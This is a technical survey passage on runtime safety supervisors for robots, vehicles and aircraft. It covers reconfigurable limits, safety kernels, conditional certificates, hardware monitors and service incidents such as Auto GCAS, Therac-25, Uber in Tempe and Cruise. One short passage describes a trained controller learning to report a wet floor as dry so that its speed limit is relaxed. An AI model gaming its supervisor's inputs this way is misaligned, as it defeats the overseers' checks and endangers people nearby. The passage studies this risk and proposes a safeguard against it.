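The decision gate may itself need a foundation model to recognise that a plan is dangerous. Kim and colleagues warn that models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, and may therefore make the same mistakes. A second model trained on the same web pages might also miss the danger of the hot pan. They call for ways to measure this dependence but do not provide one. Large models are also slow, so the action gate may have to restrict the robot's movement while the decision gate checks the plan.

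They also warn that caution adds up across modules. If three modules each add 30 centimetres for the same position error, the robot keeps 90 centimetres away when 30 would do. Similarly, five modules that each cause one unnecessary stop every 100 hours could together cause one every 20 hours.

Kim and colleagues illustrate a remedy with a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing still, holding the pan. In their design, the risk assessment gives the action gate a 1-metre moving zone around the child, rather than the 0.3 metres used for ordinary collisions. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can maintain that distance. The robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

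In this position paper, Kim and colleagues use thought experiments as examples. They built no robot and measured no failure rate. They argue convincingly that a collision filter cannot assess the meaning of a plan and that a trained model cannot guarantee its own behaviour. That supports using several kinds of protection but doesn't prove that their particular division is necessary, as they claim in the title. The action gate's guarantee also depends on the risk assessment, because the gate has no zone to enforce if the assessment misses the child. Even a correct zone depends on an assumption about how fast the child can move.

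The remedy also makes the gates harder to replace separately. The decision gate approves the plan because the action gate can maintain a clearance of 1 metre. If engineers install a new action gate that can maintain only 0.8 metres, the decision gate may approve plans that are no longer safe. The contract between the two gates therefore has to specify the required clearance.

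## How can a supervisor be reconfigured when operating conditions change?

The warehouse robot's collision module relies on the brakes achieving a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. On a freshly mopped floor, they may not, even though every module still works as specified. Engineers could set all the limits for the wettest floor the robot will meet, but it would then drive slowly all year even though the floor is wet for only a few hours. *Reconfiguration* avoids this by changing the supervisor's limits, active modules or logic after deployment.

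The table lists four methods, starting with the one that changes least.

| Method | Verified beforehand | Checked in operation | Who authorises the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a limit within a verified range | The rule for the limit, across the whole range | That the measured condition is recent and within the range | Engineers approve the range, and the supervisor sets the value |
| Choose among verified modes | Each mode and each permitted change between modes | The entry conditions, and whether the machine is recoverable in the new mode | Assessors approve the modes, and the supervisor selects one |
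| Load different monitor logic | The new logic and the loading mechanism | That the file is complete and genuine, and that the machine stays protected while it loads | A safety engineer approves each version |
| Learn a new limit | The training data, the calibration and the measured error rates | Whether the situation resembles the training data | A named person sets the limit within bounds that engineers have approved |

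### A wet floor

At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the robot needs 1.4 metres to stop on a dry floor. Suppose water on the floor halves the robot's deceleration to 1 metre per second squared. The robot still covers 0.4 metres during the delay, but its braking distance doubles from 1 metre to 2 metres, so it needs 2.4 metres to stop.

The supervisor can enlarge its margin to 2.4 metres and leave the speed alone. It can also keep the margin at 1.4 metres and cap the speed at the value of $v$ that satisfies

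$$0.2\,v + \frac{v^2}{2} = 1.4$$

which is about 1.48 metres per second. The larger margin suits long, empty aisles, where the robot rarely has anything within 2.4 metres ahead of it. In a crowded packing area it would cause constant stops, and the cap would probably get more work done despite cutting the top speed by a quarter.

Before deployment, engineers have to test the brakes on floors that cover the whole range of decelerations, here 1 to 2 metres per second squared. In operation, the supervisor has to use the lowest deceleration that fits its measurement. If it measures 1.5 with a possible error of 0.3, it should assume 1.2 and keep a margin of 2.07 metres instead of the 1.73 metres calculated from 1.5. If spilled oil lowers the deceleration to 0.8, the robot is outside the verified range and has no approved margin, so the supervisor should bring it to a safe state.

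Even a correct limit can fail to prevent a collision if the supervisor detects a change too late. Suppose the robot is 1.8 metres from a pallet and moving at 2 metres per second when the supervisor detects that the floor is wet. The supervisor enlarges its margin to 2.4 metres and intervenes at once, but the robot still hits the pallet at about 1.1 metres per second because it had already left the recoverable set for a wet floor before the new limit was applied.

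Detection tends to be late because wheel measurements give little information about grip until the vehicle brakes or accelerates. The supervisor could brake briefly at the start of each aisle and measure the deceleration, but a dry patch there would not rule out a puddle ten metres on. Where it has no recent evidence of grip, it should therefore use the strictest mode, in this case the limits for a wet floor. It should also use these limits when the moisture sensor fails, so that the fault does not return it to the looser dry-floor limits.

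"Strictest" has to mean safe in every condition that might be present, and engineers have to verify this for each machine. Driving slowly is a good default for a warehouse robot, but an aeroplane that slows down too much will stall.

### Levels of service in KARYON

Some changes in conditions require different sensors or a different way of driving, so adjusting one number is not enough. For these, engineers can prepare several complete modes. *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, by Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino, describes a *safety kernel* that selects among such modes, developed in the research project KARYON.

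In KARYON, a vehicle can perform a function at several *levels of service*. When the function is to keep a safe distance from an object ahead, level 2 allows a short distance but needs very good sensor data. Level 1 requires a longer distance, which the designers have shown to be sufficient even with poorer data. The designers state the condition for the higher level as a rule:

$$F(\text{LoS}_2) \rightarrow V_{\text{sens}} > 70$$

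One rule lets function $F$ run at level 2 only while the sensor data has a validity rating above 70. In every cycle, the kernel collects ratings and checks whether messages have arrived on time. It then sets each function to the highest level whose rules hold. The lowest level uses only components that the designers have shown to be reliable and punctual, so the kernel assumes that this level is always available.

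The kernel adjusts or reconfigures the complex part of the vehicle, for example by changing which sensor supplies the distance. Unlike a Simplex decision module, it does not correct individual commands. A vehicle with such a kernel would still need a monitor and a fallback controller in case its planner makes a bad plan from good data.

An input that is occasionally late could make the vehicle alternate between levels. To prevent this, the kernel reclassifies an input only after a set number of late or on-time messages in a row. The designers have to include this waiting time in the delay. If messages are due every 100 milliseconds and the kernel tolerates two late ones, a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers another 40 centimetres before the kernel reacts.

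The kernel itself must also finish on time. Casimiro and colleagues require that

$$N\,C_{\text{packet}} + C_{\text{check}} \le T$$

where $N$ is the largest number of incoming messages per cycle, $C_{\text{packet}}$ the longest time needed to process one, $C_{\text{check}}$ the longest time for the periodic checks and $T$ the length of the cycle. With at most 50 messages of 1 millisecond each and 30 milliseconds of checks, the kernel needs 80 milliseconds and fits into a 100-millisecond cycle. If a faulty component sends 80 messages, it needs 110 and misses its deadline. Casimiro and colleagues therefore propose a hardware observer that watches the computer's internal bus, counts the messages and times each cycle without slowing the software. The observer reports a violation, but the designers still have to decide what happens next. The obvious response is to force the lowest level of service,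 which would require a connection that works when the kernel does not.

The team tested two implementations of the kernel on different platforms and compared their performance. Such tests can show whether the kernel is fast enough, but not whether 70 is the right threshold, which depends on the designers' safety analysis. The validity rating is also a weak point. The kernel can time messages itself, but it gets the rating from components in the complex part of the vehicle. A camera program that rated its output incorrectly could report 95 in fog and keep the vehicle at level 2.

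### Certificates with conditions

KARYON's designers know all the components in advance. But a farmer may connect a tractor from one manufacturer to a baler from another, and nobody can analyse every combination beforehand. *Conditional safety certificates* (ConSerts) let the machines complete part of the safety argument after they are connected. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) explains them with a baler that controls the tractor's speed and steering.

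The idea is part of a wider effort to carry out some certification during operation. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) points out that an adaptive system's behaviour is not final until after deployment, so part of its certification is left until then. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) places ConSerts alongside Rushby's proposal for "just-in-time" certification, which applies development-stage analysis methods during operation.

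A ConSert contains several possible *guarantees*, ordered from best to worst. Each depends on *demands*, which other machines have to meet, and on *runtime evidence*, which the system checks for itself. Experts or an authorised body examine the whole argument before they issue the certificate. In operation, software only has to find out which conditions are true. For the warehouse robot, a simple ConSert might contain these three guarantees:

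$$\begin{aligned} g_{\text{full}} &= \text{brakes tested} \wedge \text{sensor healthy} \wedge \text{floor dry}\\ g_{\text{reduced}} &= \text{brakes tested}\\ g_{\text{default}} &= \text{true} \end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". The full guarantee permits 2 metres per second, the reduced one permits 1.48, and the default keeps the robot stationary. If the moisture sensor fails, the full guarantee is no longer available, so the supervisor selects the reduced one without needing a special rule for that failure.

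The baler example is structured similarly. When a bale is complete, the tractor stops so that the baler can eject it. If the tractor then started to move by itself, it could kill someone standing nearby. Near houses, where people are more likely to be present, the protection against this has to meet level d of the agricultural safety standard, while the less demanding level c is enough in remote fields. The best guarantee therefore permits full automation everywhere, and the middle one permits it only in certain areas. The default guarantee is always available but rules out automated steering and starting from a standstill.

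When the farmer connects the machines, those that don't depend on others evaluate their conditions first and pass on the results. The baling application combines them and determines the best guarantee it can offer. The manufacturers have to agree beforehand on a common language for guarantees and on who is responsible for the combined system. In the example, the maker of the baling application is responsible.

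Schneider and colleagues present a worked example, not a field trial, and assume that GPS and a map can safely determine whether the tractor is near houses. If the map is out of date, every machine could evaluate its certificate correctly and still select the wrong guarantee. Runtime evidence also has to be either true or false, so a braking measurement of 1.9 with an error of 0.5 must become "dry" or "not dry", which leaves the uncertainty out of the certificate. The team lists uncertainty among the problems it has yet to solve.

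### New formulas for a monitor on a chip

A ConSert can only select guarantees that engineers prepared in advance. If the warehouse adds a cold store with an icy floor, the supervisor may need a new rule. Changing a rule in an FPGA often means regenerating the circuit, as Moosbrugger, Rozier and Schumann (2017) note in *R2U2* about several earlier hardware monitors. Their own monitor, R2U2, has general circuits for evaluating logical formulas, so engineers can change a formula without changing the circuits.

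The formulas can include deadlines, which Safe-ROS lost when its developers translated their stopping rule. A rule for the wet floor might be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{wet} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}\; v \le 1.48\big)$$

This formula requires the robot to slow to 1.48 metres per second within one second of every detection of a wet floor. At a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, with the usual delay, the robot needs about 0.72 seconds, so the deadline is realistic. For the cold store, engineers might replace 1.48 with a lower speed and load the new formula.

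The team proved the circuits for the temporal formulas correct, and that proof remains valid when a formula changes, but it does not show that the new formula is the right one. Engineers also need evidence that the tool that translates formulas into a form the chip can use is correct. R2U2's *Overview* describes a separate compiler for this task. The second "R" in the project's name, which once stood for "Responsive", now stands for "Reconfigurable".

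A formula with a deadline has a drawback as a safety limit because the monitor cannot report a violation until the deadline has passed. If the robot does not slow down at all, it travels 2 metres before the one-second deadline. The formula is useful for detecting that a reconfiguration has failed, but another rule, such as the stopping distance, has to prevent a collision in the meantime.

Schumann, Rozier and colleagues, in *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management*, demonstrated the monitor on flight-test data from Swift, a small unmanned NASA aircraft. One example rule requires an aircraft to reach 600 feet within five minutes of the take-off command. The monitor can read the aircraft's data but cannot change it, so adding the monitor does not require recertifying the flight software. Moosbrugger and colleagues later used a smaller unmanned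 NASA aircraft, DragonEye, with a wingspan of 1.1 metres. They simulated attacks on it, including false GPS signals and attempts to take over its radio link.

These demonstrations covered only detection, not intervention. The 2017 design also prevents attackers from reprogramming the monitor in flight, but this would be of little use if the aircraft accepted new formulas over the same radio link that the attackers were trying to control. It is therefore safest to load a formula on the ground, after an engineer has approved it, and then test the monitor by deliberately breaking the new rule.

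### Loading a fallback controller on demand

An FPGA can also replace part of its own circuit while the rest keeps working, a process called *partial reconfiguration*. The *Dynamic Simplex Architecture*, described by Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues in *Leveraging the Partial Reconfiguration Capability of FPGAs for Processor-Based Fail-Operational Systems*, uses this process to create a fallback processor only when the main processor fails. Until then, that area of the chip can do other work, such as speeding up image processing.

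The main processor has two cores that run the same instructions. If their results differ, the design goes through these steps:

1. A control unit receives the error signal.
2. It cuts off the failed processor's access to shared devices such as sensor and actuator connections, and gives access to the fallback.
3. It copies a prepared circuit, which contains the fallback processor and its software, from memory to the FPGA.
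4. The new processor starts and takes over.

A partially loaded circuit can produce random signals, so a *decoupling block* separates it from the rest of the chip until it finishes loading. The control unit runs on a processor with triple redundancy, because an error there could disable both the main processor and the fallback.

In the first version of the design, the change took an average of 1.5 milliseconds, almost all of it spent copying the circuit. Narrowing the replaceable area reduced this to 0.82 milliseconds. An equivalent design with a permanent fallback processor needed 0.00531 milliseconds. Loading on demand is therefore about 150 times slower, but it uses less than half as much of the chip's basic logic during normal operation.

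No processor performs the function during the change, which takes 0.82 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 1.6 millimetres in that time, which hardly matters, but the same gap would take up a fifth of the control period of the balancing pendulum in Pisa. The copying time was consistent, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002 milliseconds over 100 measurements, so designers can allow for it. But it depends on where the fallback is placed on the chip, and in some positions it exceeded 3.5 milliseconds.

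Dörr and colleagues triggered the change with an artificial processor error and assumed that no other fault could occur. If the stored circuit were damaged, the chip would load a defective fallback when the processor failed. The control unit would therefore have to check it regularly during normal operation, since checking it after the failure would add to the delay.

The experiment responds to a fault in the machine rather than a change in conditions such as a wet floor, but designers could load a monitor for new conditions in the same way. They should not overwrite the old monitor, because that would leave the robot unprotected while the new one loaded. With two replaceable areas, the old monitor can keep working until the new one has loaded and passed a test. However, the second area uses some of the space that loading on demand was meant to save.

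Reconfiguring whole computers can take much longer. *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stoffel, 2025) describes a system that compares the results of two control units and starts the software on a third only when the two results differ. The third result shows which unit is faulty. In tests on a bench and in a heavy truck, the longest time to deal with a fault was 3.2 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a truck travels 64 metres in that time. The system reconfigures the computers that drive the truck rather than a supervisor, but a supervisor that took as long to reconfigure would need another safety mechanism in the meantime.

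### A limit taken from a photograph

Some limits are easier to show than to write down, so *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user set them with a photograph of the outcome the robot must avoid. A user could do this for a robot arm that sweeps small objects across a table and has to keep them out of one area today and another tomorrow.

Their supervisor contains a *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings to predict how a camera scene will change after each command. The model converts each image into a set of numbers. Another network compares the current scene with the forbidden one, and a third estimates how close the robot would come to the forbidden scene even if the fallback did its best to avoid it. The supervisor applies this rule:

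$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } V\big(f(z,u_{\text{des}});\,z_c\big) > \delta \\ u_{\text{fb}}(z;\,z_c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ represents the current scene, $z_c$ the photograph, and $f$ the model's prediction of the next scene. $V$ is the third network's estimate, which is higher for safer scenes, and $\delta$ is the threshold for intervention. The primary controller issues the command $u_{\text{des}}$, and the fallback issues $u_{\text{fb}}$.

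The team set the threshold $\delta$ using pairs of images labelled as showing the same failure. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, chooses $\delta$ so that the system will recognise at least a chosen share of new pairs of the same kind. With 999 pairs and a target of 90 per cent, the method ranks the pairs from most to least similar and sets $\delta$ to the score of the 900th. The target was 99.5 per cent in the simulation and 90 per cent for the robot arm, so even if the guarantee holds, the arm may fail to recognise one forbidden scene in ten.

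That guarantee covers recognising a forbidden scene, but a supervisor has to foresee it while there is still time to act. Foreseeing it depends on $V$, which Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge they did not calibrate. They assume that its errors are small.

That assumption can be checked in their simulation, where a vehicle moved at a constant 1 metre per second and could steer but not stop. It started in positions from which an ideal controller could have avoided the forbidden circle. AnySafe's fallback succeeded in 92.4 per cent of runs, against 90.8 per cent for a supervisor trained for one fixed circle. Adaptability therefore did not lower the success rate, but about one run in thirteen still failed. The published error rates also imply that AnySafe classed 8 per cent of the truly unsafe states as safe, twice the fixed supervisor's share. The comparison is not exact, because the team tested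 the fixed supervisor only on a circle in the middle of the area and AnySafe on 50 different constraints.

In the robot-arm experiment, AnySafe's adaptability let it detect a danger that three fixed supervisors missed. The team had trained each fixed supervisor for a different area of the table, then specified a forbidden area between two of those areas. Any system that chooses among prepared modes can miss conditions that fall between them. When the team restricted AnySafe to the nearest of nine typical constraints in the simulation, the share of unsafe states that it classed as safe rose from 8 to 22 per cent.

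In another test, the team replayed 30 recorded sweeps that had brought the objects close to a forbidden area. The team reports that with AnySafe, the objects came too close in less than 2 per cent of cases. But AnySafe can adapt only to images like those in the world model's training data. Given a photograph of a new kind of spill, it might set a meaningless limit without signalling any uncertainty.

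Retraining a primary controller usually leaves the evidence for a fixed supervisor intact. With AnySafe, the limit changes, so the evidence has to cover every limit a user might set. In the arm experiments, the primary controller was a person operating the arm by remote control. The networks had already finished training, and only the photograph changed during operation.

A new photograph can also lift a restriction set by an earlier one. In one of the team's examples, the arm first has to keep objects out of an area and later has to collect them there while avoiding a different area. If the first area contained something fragile, someone with the authority to lift the restriction would have to confirm the change.

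A more cautious design would let learned limits add restrictions to a verified rule but never replace it. For the warehouse robot, the supervisor would use the lower of two speed limits:

$$v_{\max} = \min\big(v_{\text{verified}},\; v_{\text{learned}}\big)$$

The network cannot relax the verified limit, so the limit still applies if the network misclassifies a wet floor as dry. Misclassifying a dry floor as wet can cause false interventions that delay the robot. The disadvantage is that the network can never let the robot move faster than the verified rule allows, although allowing higher speeds was one reason for adapting the limits.

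### Getting safely from one mode to another

Switching between two safe modes can be unsafe. Suppose the robot is on the wet floor at 2 metres per second, with the larger margin of 2.4 metres. When it is 2.45 metres from a pallet, the supervisor switches to the capped mode, which has a limit of 1.48 metres per second and a margin of 1.4 metres. To protect its cargo, the robot slows gently, at 0.5 metres per second squared after the usual delay. It is still moving at 1.83 metres per second when it reaches the new margin. The fallback then brakes as hard as the floor allows, but the robot hits the pallet at about 0.95 metres per second.

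The supervisor followed the rules of both modes, but the smaller margin was valid only once the robot had slowed down. It should have kept the larger margin until the measured speed was below 1.48. In general, a supervisor may begin a change only if the machine would reach no unsafe state during the longest time the change can take and would end in the recoverable set of the new mode. This is the test for a single command, extended over that time. Engineers have to base this test on the protection available during the change, so they cannot count on a fallback that is still loading.

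The supervisor can postpone a change that it chooses, but not a change in the environment, such as the floor becoming wet. If the floor may become wet without warning, the robot must always be able to stop on either surface, which for this robot means obeying the wet-floor limits everywhere. Advance warning makes higher speeds possible. If a map marks the wet area and the robot knows its position, it can drive at 2 metres per second on the dry floor and begin to slow down 85 centimetres before the wet area. Any error in its position adds to that distance.

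Returning to the dry-floor limits is easier to prove safe. A robot that could stop on the wet floor can also stop on a dry one, so its current state is recoverable in the new mode. The risk is that the readings are wrong and the floor may still be wet. The supervisor should therefore tighten its limits after one wet reading but relax them only after many dry ones.

### Who may relax a limit?

The primary controller should not supply that evidence. Suppose the supervisor selects a speed limit based on whether the controller's camera network classifies the floor as dry. In strong reflected light, the network may misclassify a wet floor as dry. The primary controller then drives too fast, and the supervisor permits it because of the same error.

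Training can make this worse. If developers reward a network for finishing deliveries quickly, and one of its outputs can raise the speed limit, training will favour the values that raise it. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because reporting "dry" leads to faster deliveries and so to higher rewards. Developers can remove this incentive by giving the network no output that can relax a limit.

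The network may still request a stricter limit. If it detects a puddle, the supervisor can cap the speed without checking whether the puddle is real, because a mistake only causes a delay. The supervisor must still apply the transition test, since an abrupt stop could be dangerous on a road or in front of another vehicle.

To relax a limit, the supervisor needs evidence from its own sensors or permission from somebody outside the primary controller. For example, a warehouse manager might confirm that an aisle is dry. That permission should apply only to the aisle the manager inspected and should expire after a set time, so that the wet-floor limits return if nobody renews it. The manager should be able to choose only modes that engineers have already verified. Anything beyond those modes is a design change, which may need new approval.

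## What has happened in service, with and without an independent supervisor?

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing in autumn 2014, is one of the few supervisors with a long record of routine use. It supervises the pilot, who is the primary controller. Pilots sometimes faint in hard turns, lose their bearings or concentrate too long on a target, and then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Shortly before the system went into production, Air Force Materiel Command reported that such crashes had destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people since 1979.

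Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that engineers had given the F-16 six warning systems without changing its accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and conscious pilots thought the alarms came too early, so they ignored them or switched them off.

### How the F-16 decides to pull up

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes how the system predicts a collision. The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights. The software uses the aircraft's position and heading to select a fan-shaped area of the map ahead, which bends into the turn if the aircraft is turning. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which reduces the terrain to a single profile.

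The software also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, by rolling its wings level and then pulling up at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity. If any part of that path touches the profile, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre. This tests whether the aircraft is about to leave the recoverable set. A simpler test of whether it is heading for the ground would interrupt every diving attack.

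The design has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. The system stays inactive if a recovery might damage the aircraft or obstruct the pilot. For example, the open-source version documented in FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* disables itself when it cannot confirm its orientation readings, because a recovery based on the wrong orientation could steer the aircraft into the ground.

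Test pilots dived at the ground from many angles to find out how late the system could act. According to the magazine, they did not want to come within about 1.5 seconds of impact. The engineers therefore set the system to intervene when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers 50 to 165 metres in that time. Acting this late prevents many false interventions but leaves little room for errors in the map or position data. The pilot can also override the system.

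### How separate is it?

Auto GCAS is only partly separate from the rest of the aircraft. Griffin and colleagues require the software that commands the recovery to run in the flight control computer, which has redundant channels, because an error there could crash the aircraft. The terrain and prediction software may run on ordinary avionics without a backup. Integrity monitors in the flight control system check that software before allowing a recovery.

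F-16s with digital flight controls needed no new hardware. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the system was "purely a software update". It uses the aircraft's own GPS and inertial navigation. Older F-16s have analogue flight control computers with no software to update, so Griffin and colleagues designed a digital processor card for a spare slot in each of the computer's four channels. The recovery commands join the pilot's stick and pedal signals before the signals reach the analogue circuits, which stay unchanged.

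Sharing sensors is less of a problem when the primary controller is human, because a pilot who faints does not corrupt the GPS data. The F-16's record is therefore weak evidence for a supervisor that shares its GPS with a neural network. The rule that the supervisor switches itself off when in doubt also assumes that a competent pilot is usually in control. With an unverified network in control, that rule would remove the protection just when the sensors became unreliable.

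### How many aircraft has it saved?

Hobbs and colleagues describe the best-documented case, from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded and his instructor radioed three times. At the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder. He had not responded to the earlier calls and had only seconds left, so the evidence that the system saved him is strong.

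The first save, in November 2014, during a steep strafing attack, is harder to judge. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the recovery height as just over 500 feet in one passage and 1,680 feet in another. It also reports that the pilot pulled 7 g himself and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone. He was evidently conscious, so only a reconstruction of the flight could show whether he would have pulled up in time without the system.

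The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the highest US government count. An earlier account by the laboratory gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

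The FAA VAIL Project also claims that the Air Force had no such crash in the eight years after it installed the system. If that record is complete, it is better evidence than the saves, because nobody has to judge what would have happened without the system. However, the system might not have prevented every crash of an aircraft that lacked it. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026, while Auto GCAS for its fleet was still unfinished. The system could have prevented that loss only if the aircraft could still pull up, which an F-16 with a failed engine may be unable to do.

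### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that machine-learning software can fly. According to DefenseScoop (2024), it made 21 test flights for a US military research programme between December 2022 and September 2023, and flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Edwards Air Force Base reports nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put the aircraft little more than a second apart if that was the closing speed.

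Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or about 4,800 lines per flight. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes nearly daily reprogramming of the learned agents during three test periods. The line count does not measure changes to a neural network's internal values, so it does not show how often the team retrained the networks.

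The aircraft, originally built to imitate other aircraft, already had a safety layer for experimental control software. If a quantity such as the load on the airframe passes a set limit, this layer disconnects the experimental computer and returns the controls to a safety pilot. Limits on the aircraft's own motion do not keep it away from another aircraft, so the team relied on combat training rules and on the pilots aboard, who could also disconnect the agent. The team also flew defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones. The research agency DARPA reported that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

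The trials show that a team can change learned flight software almost daily when something else limits the software's authority, but not that the safety layer would be sufficient without a crew. Even if none of the 21 flights had a dangerous failure, the true rate could be as high as 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. A later campaign added 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, with software from another supplier and its own safety constraints, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*.

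### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three died of their injuries. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. The manufacturer left some of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

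On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. X-ray treatment needs a far stronger beam, which the machine weakens before it reaches the patient. The software missed part of the correction because it was still setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the patient received an almost unweakened beam. The dose sensors could not measure so much radiation and gave too low a reading, so the operator tried again and gave him a second overdose. He died five months later. The same fault killed another patient at the clinic after a treatment in April.

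The best evidence for the value of the missing hardware comes from an older machine, the Therac-20. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same software fault in a Therac-20 there. When new students entered and edited treatments in unusual ways, fuses and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The staff had considered this a nuisance, but the protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on when the fault occurred.

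This comparison supports the claim that independent hardware would have prevented the Tyler overdoses, but it does not cover all six accidents. In Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, a different fault made the software skip a position check whenever a counter overflowed to zero. Investigators never established the cause of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. Leveson and Turner also blame poor software engineering and a manufacturer that was slow to believe reports of injuries. The eventual repairs included an independent circuit to shut off the beam.

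### The disabled brakes in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system and one human operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructs the last seconds:

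- At 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected her. It classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous movement each time the class changed. It therefore never predicted that she would cross the car's path.
- At 1.2 seconds, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency action, to avoid needless braking after false alarms.
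- At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

The pause reduced false interventions but also caused the system to miss a necessary one. Without the pause, braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's system allowed, would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 miles per hour if the brakes had responded instantly. The system was also not designed to brake that hard when braking could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it.

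Volvo's factory collision warning and automatic emergency braking might have acted earlier, but Uber's installation disabled them whenever Uber's own system was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other, and Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands, so the car lacked a decision module for the brakes.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the factory functions on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. These results support the claim that the factory system would probably have prevented this collision or made it less severe. However, Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulations did not measure how often the functions would have braked needlessly during Uber's tests.

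The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the disabled functions, as the probable cause. It found that she had been looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. A human operator is a useful fallback only while paying attention. Uber later changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's functions could remain active.

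### The wrong fallback in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

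Exponent traced this second movement to a classification error. The car had lost accurate track of the pedestrian and classified the impact as a side collision. Its software was designed to move the car out of the traffic lane after a side collision, but to keep it in place after a frontal one. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended early because the car detected abnormal wheel motion, not because it detected a person.

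The fallback carried out its task, but the software had selected it for the wrong situation. Moving out of the lane is sensible after a minor bump, because a stationary car may block an ambulance, but it is unsafe when someone is under the car. A second computer using the same rule and the same object track would have made the same mistake. To avoid it, the computer would have needed other evidence, such as data from a sensor under the car, or a rule to keep the car still until a person had confirmed that nobody was underneath.

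Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving any further. This is evidence that the dragging was avoidable, but not that a human would have avoided the first impact. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

The number of saves depends on how often pilots get into danger as well as on how well Auto GCAS works. To estimate how often it misses a necessary intervention, engineers have to know how many were necessary. Suppose there were 11 and the system handled them all. The largest miss probability $p$ that is still compatible with this record, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

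$$(1-p)^{11} = 0.05$$

which gives about 24 per cent. Test flights add much more data. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, which would lower the limit to about 0.18 per cent. But the test team chose those dives, and they may not resemble the ones that kill pilots.

Calculating a crash rate per flight hour requires knowing how many hours the aircraft flew. If 600 F-16s each flew 300 hours a year, they would log 1.8 million hours in ten years. Even if none of them hit the ground, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7 crashes per million hours. That may be a great improvement for a fighter, but it is far above the one failure per billion hours that commercial aviation demands.

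False interventions should be counted separately. If the same fleet had one unnecessary recovery every 10,000 hours, there would be 18 a year, compared with one or two saves. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each one. The magazine notes that a sudden pull-up could cause a collision with another aircraft. The tests cannot show how often unnecessary recoveries would happen in service either, because the team was deliberately provoking recoveries, about one every five minutes.

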